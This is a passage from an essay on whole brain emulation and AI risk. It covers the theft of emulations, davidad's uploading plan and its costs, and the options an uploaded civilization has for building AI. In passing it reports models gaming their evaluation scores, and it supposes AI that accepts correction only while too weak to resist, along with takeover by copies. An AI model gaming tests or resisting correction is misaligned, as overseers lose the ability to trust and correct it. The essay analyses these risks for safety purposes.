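Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that much of the danger depends on computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can reliably control who uses their processors, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if attackers can easily steal processor time.

Theft would also end a careful project's lead. A thief could copy 2 petabytes of brain data over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link in about 11 hours. Copying a distilled emulation that fits in the memory of eight H100s would take 13 seconds. A rival that stole a whole research team this way would also get the team's training and unpublished ideas.

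Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend developing emulation through open science and free software, because they see some reason to think that computers can be made secure enough. They add that openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is unavoidable. Openness also conflicts with Bostrom's hope for a long lead, since published methods help competitors catch up. A government would have to weigh the risk of a secretive leader against the risk of a close race.

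They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The high running costs estimated earlier support this for the near future, since such costs would limit the number of emulations. With less confidence, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first population of emulations would then be larger and more varied, making it harder for copies of one person to take over.

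### A gradual handover or a single advance

How much warning emulations would get depends on how designed AI improves. Hanson expects a gradual handover. Asked in Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?* why emulations would do the work instead of advanced algorithms, he pointed to the centuries people have spent automating jobs. In his main case, emulations see the economy double ten times before AI overtakes them.

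Suppose AI takes over another tenth of all work each time the economy doubles. If the economy doubles monthly and emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, they have 83 subjective years to study AI that does 10% of the work before it does 20%. They can find out which training methods produce bad goals while they can still easily switch the AI off.

Others think a single advance could take AI from a minor role to superiority in almost everything. Experience with weaker systems might then be a poor guide to how stronger ones would behave, because a weak AI may accept correction only because it cannot resist.

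Large language models fit neither view perfectly. One training method improved AI's performance in many fields at once, which would be unlikely if intelligence were a collection of tools, as Hanson believes. But the improvement took years, and testers caught models gaming their scores before AI could do most jobs. Early systems can reveal problems, as people who expect a gradual handover say, but developers still have to solve those problems before competition leads them to deploy something stronger. Emulations might have only days or weeks of calendar time to agree on a delay.

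### Uploading researchers to solve alignment

Some people want to use emulations to solve alignment before anyone builds a superhuman AI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue, discusses a plan by the researcher known as davidad to upload alignment researchers and run them faster, instead of making them more productive. OpenAI had a similar plan at the time, to build an automated alignment researcher, but davidad's supporters hoped an uploaded human would be easier to trust than a language model. Davidad described his plan as the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

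According to davidad, a brain scan has to show how densely each kind of signalling protein is packed in the membranes of brain cells. He reasons that because people react quickly, individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can cross the tiny gap at a synapse but can't travel much farther, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical. Voltages in brain tissue exist only across membranes, where proteins turn chemical signals into electrical ones. He expects at least dozens of kinds of these proteins to matter, and the scan might tell them apart by attaching a different colour code to each. He thought there was about a 70% chance that these proteins would prove a serious obstacle.

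The participants estimated the cost of the scan as follows:

1. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling it elevenfold in each direction makes it about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. A light-sheet microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the scan takes roughly 6 million microscope-years.
3. Finishing in ten years requires 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

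If a synapse's size and shape turned out to predict its proteins, powerful X-ray machines could do the imaging with about $3 billion of equipment. Estimates of the microscope time needed have also fallen nearly 400-fold since 2023, to 16,000 microscope-years, although the newer estimate is based on a combination of methods that nobody has yet built.

Even a successful scan might not produce a useful researcher. The argument from fast reactions leaves out the slower chemistry of learning. According to the dialogue, an upload might resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories. Such an upload could think for a thousand subjective years without building on the previous day's work.

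The participants also disagreed about how human the result would be. Sandberg distinguished human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which behave like people but work differently inside. He thought researchers could tell them apart by checking whether an upload's responses have the same causes as a living brain's. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* is more pessimistic because developers may use machine learning to fill gaps in the brain model. The result might match a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as its non-human learning rules changed it. An alignment project that relied on such a mind would face the same alignment problem it was trying to solve.

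Cost is another obstacle. At five times human speed, 100 uploaded researchers would do 500 researcher-years of work in a calendar year. They would need 2 million chips, which would rent for about $48 billion a year at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour. Hiring 500 biological researchers would cost $200 million a year if each cost $400,000. The uploads would be worth the extra money only if the research required a long series of steps that had to be done in order, so that hiring more people wouldn't speed it up. Designed AI is also likely to arrive first, in which case the uploads would come too late to help with the decisions they were meant to inform.

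### Turning an emulation into a superintelligence

A more ambitious plan would improve an emulation until it was superintelligent, in the hope that it would keep its human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* is favourable to this goal, despite its title. It argues that a true emulation would be at least mostly aligned and could use its growing intelligence to protect humanity from other AI. It calls the plan very risky, since the emulated person might accidentally damage their own values or be corrupted by power, but probably worth the risk. Its objection, described earlier, is that AI developers could use findings from the research along the way.

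Critics writing in 2026 had doubts about the plan itself:

- *Competitors would have to wait.* Designed AI will probably be more capable when the first emulation runs, and easier to improve. Everyone would have to stop improving it while one group enhanced a person.
- *Enhancement is a large change.* Ordinary drugs can alter someone's personality, and making a person vastly more intelligent would require much more than a drug.
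- *Developers may understand AI better.* They can inspect and test a designed system whose architecture they chose, and will have spent far more effort on making it safe. An inaccurate upload might behave as if drunk or insane.

These objections are strong where designed AI already exists and people are free to use it, but weaker under a long moratorium, when engineers could take years over each change. A partly corrupted human might also be a less terrible ruler than an AI with arbitrary goals. But that person could still do great harm, and might have vices such as cruelty that an indifferent machine would lack.

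### Four choices

An uploaded civilization could decide against designed AI, build only narrow systems, build an aligned successor, or merge with the AI it makes. Each choice would affect the position of human-derived minds differently.

| Choice | Their share of paid work | Their wealth and control |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Nearly all, apart from work done by biological humans and ordinary software | Nearly complete while the ban holds |
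| Build only narrow systems | Falls as the systems improve | Large while the systems stay narrow |
| Build an aligned successor | Close to zero | Whatever the successor's goals reserve for them |
| Merge | Possibly most, if hybrids count | Large for hybrids, perhaps very small for faithful copies |

*Abstaining* keeps their share highest but lasts only as long as the ban, and bans tend to fail eventually. It may be most useful for gaining time for safety research. Suppose a planned launch of AI now would have a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a rushed launch after the ban collapsed would have a 60% chance. If the ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, waiting another year adds about 0.4 percentage points of risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research reduces the risk of a planned launch by more than that. If research stalls, further delay increases the risk, unless the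 civilization expects never to build AI.

*Narrow systems* would each do a limited job, such as designing medicines or checking contracts. Suppose they did 95 of every 100 hours of work on 16 chips each, while emulations did the other five at 4,000 chips per subjective hour. Emulations would do only 5% of the work but use about 93% of the computing. Owners could free almost all of those chips by making the narrow systems slightly more general, so they would have a constant incentive to loosen the limit. Compliance would also be hard to inspect, because today's most useful models combine many skills in a single network, and determining everything a network can do is harder than counting chips.

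*An aligned successor* would take over nearly all the work, but could protect its makers better than any treaty. The outcome would depend on the goals they gave it. Bostrom discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which the AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, and would act only where those wishes agreed. People with opposing beliefs might both accept this, because each expects better-informed people to agree with them.

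The makers would have to decide whose wishes count. Bostrom suggests starting with all living adult humans on Earth, who could then extend the group. In an uploaded civilization, that starting group might leave out the makers. Copies raise the same problem here as in elections, and giving each scanned person one share is again the obvious answer.

Emulations might prefer to settle such questions themselves. A participant in the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* hopes that some uploads could fully work out their own values, or at least build an AI that could. Byrnes would accept less certainty. He compares a superintelligent AI to the next generation of humans, whose decisions we can't predict but whom we can try to raise with good dispositions. His opponent in that discussion doubts that good initial goals are enough, because nobody knows how to keep an AI's goals the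 same as it reflects on and changes itself. If those goals changed, human-derived minds could lose a guaranteed share long after a successful launch.

The successor might also have interests of its own. Bradley and Saad argue that aligning AI can conflict with treating it ethically. Emulations might know such alignment methods from experience, since their employers could have copied them, deceived them in staged tests and reset them. Some might refuse to do the same to another mind, and others might offer it part of their share in return for its cooperation.

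*Merging* through the piecemeal replacement described earlier would avoid a clear handover from one kind of mind to another. The alignment problem would remain, because each module might influence the whole mind in ways its owner hadn't intended. Salamon and Shulman warn that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. If everyone merged, the whole population might count as human-derived by descent without including a single faithful copy. The civilization could keep unmodified scans in storage, but it would need a further reason to run them.
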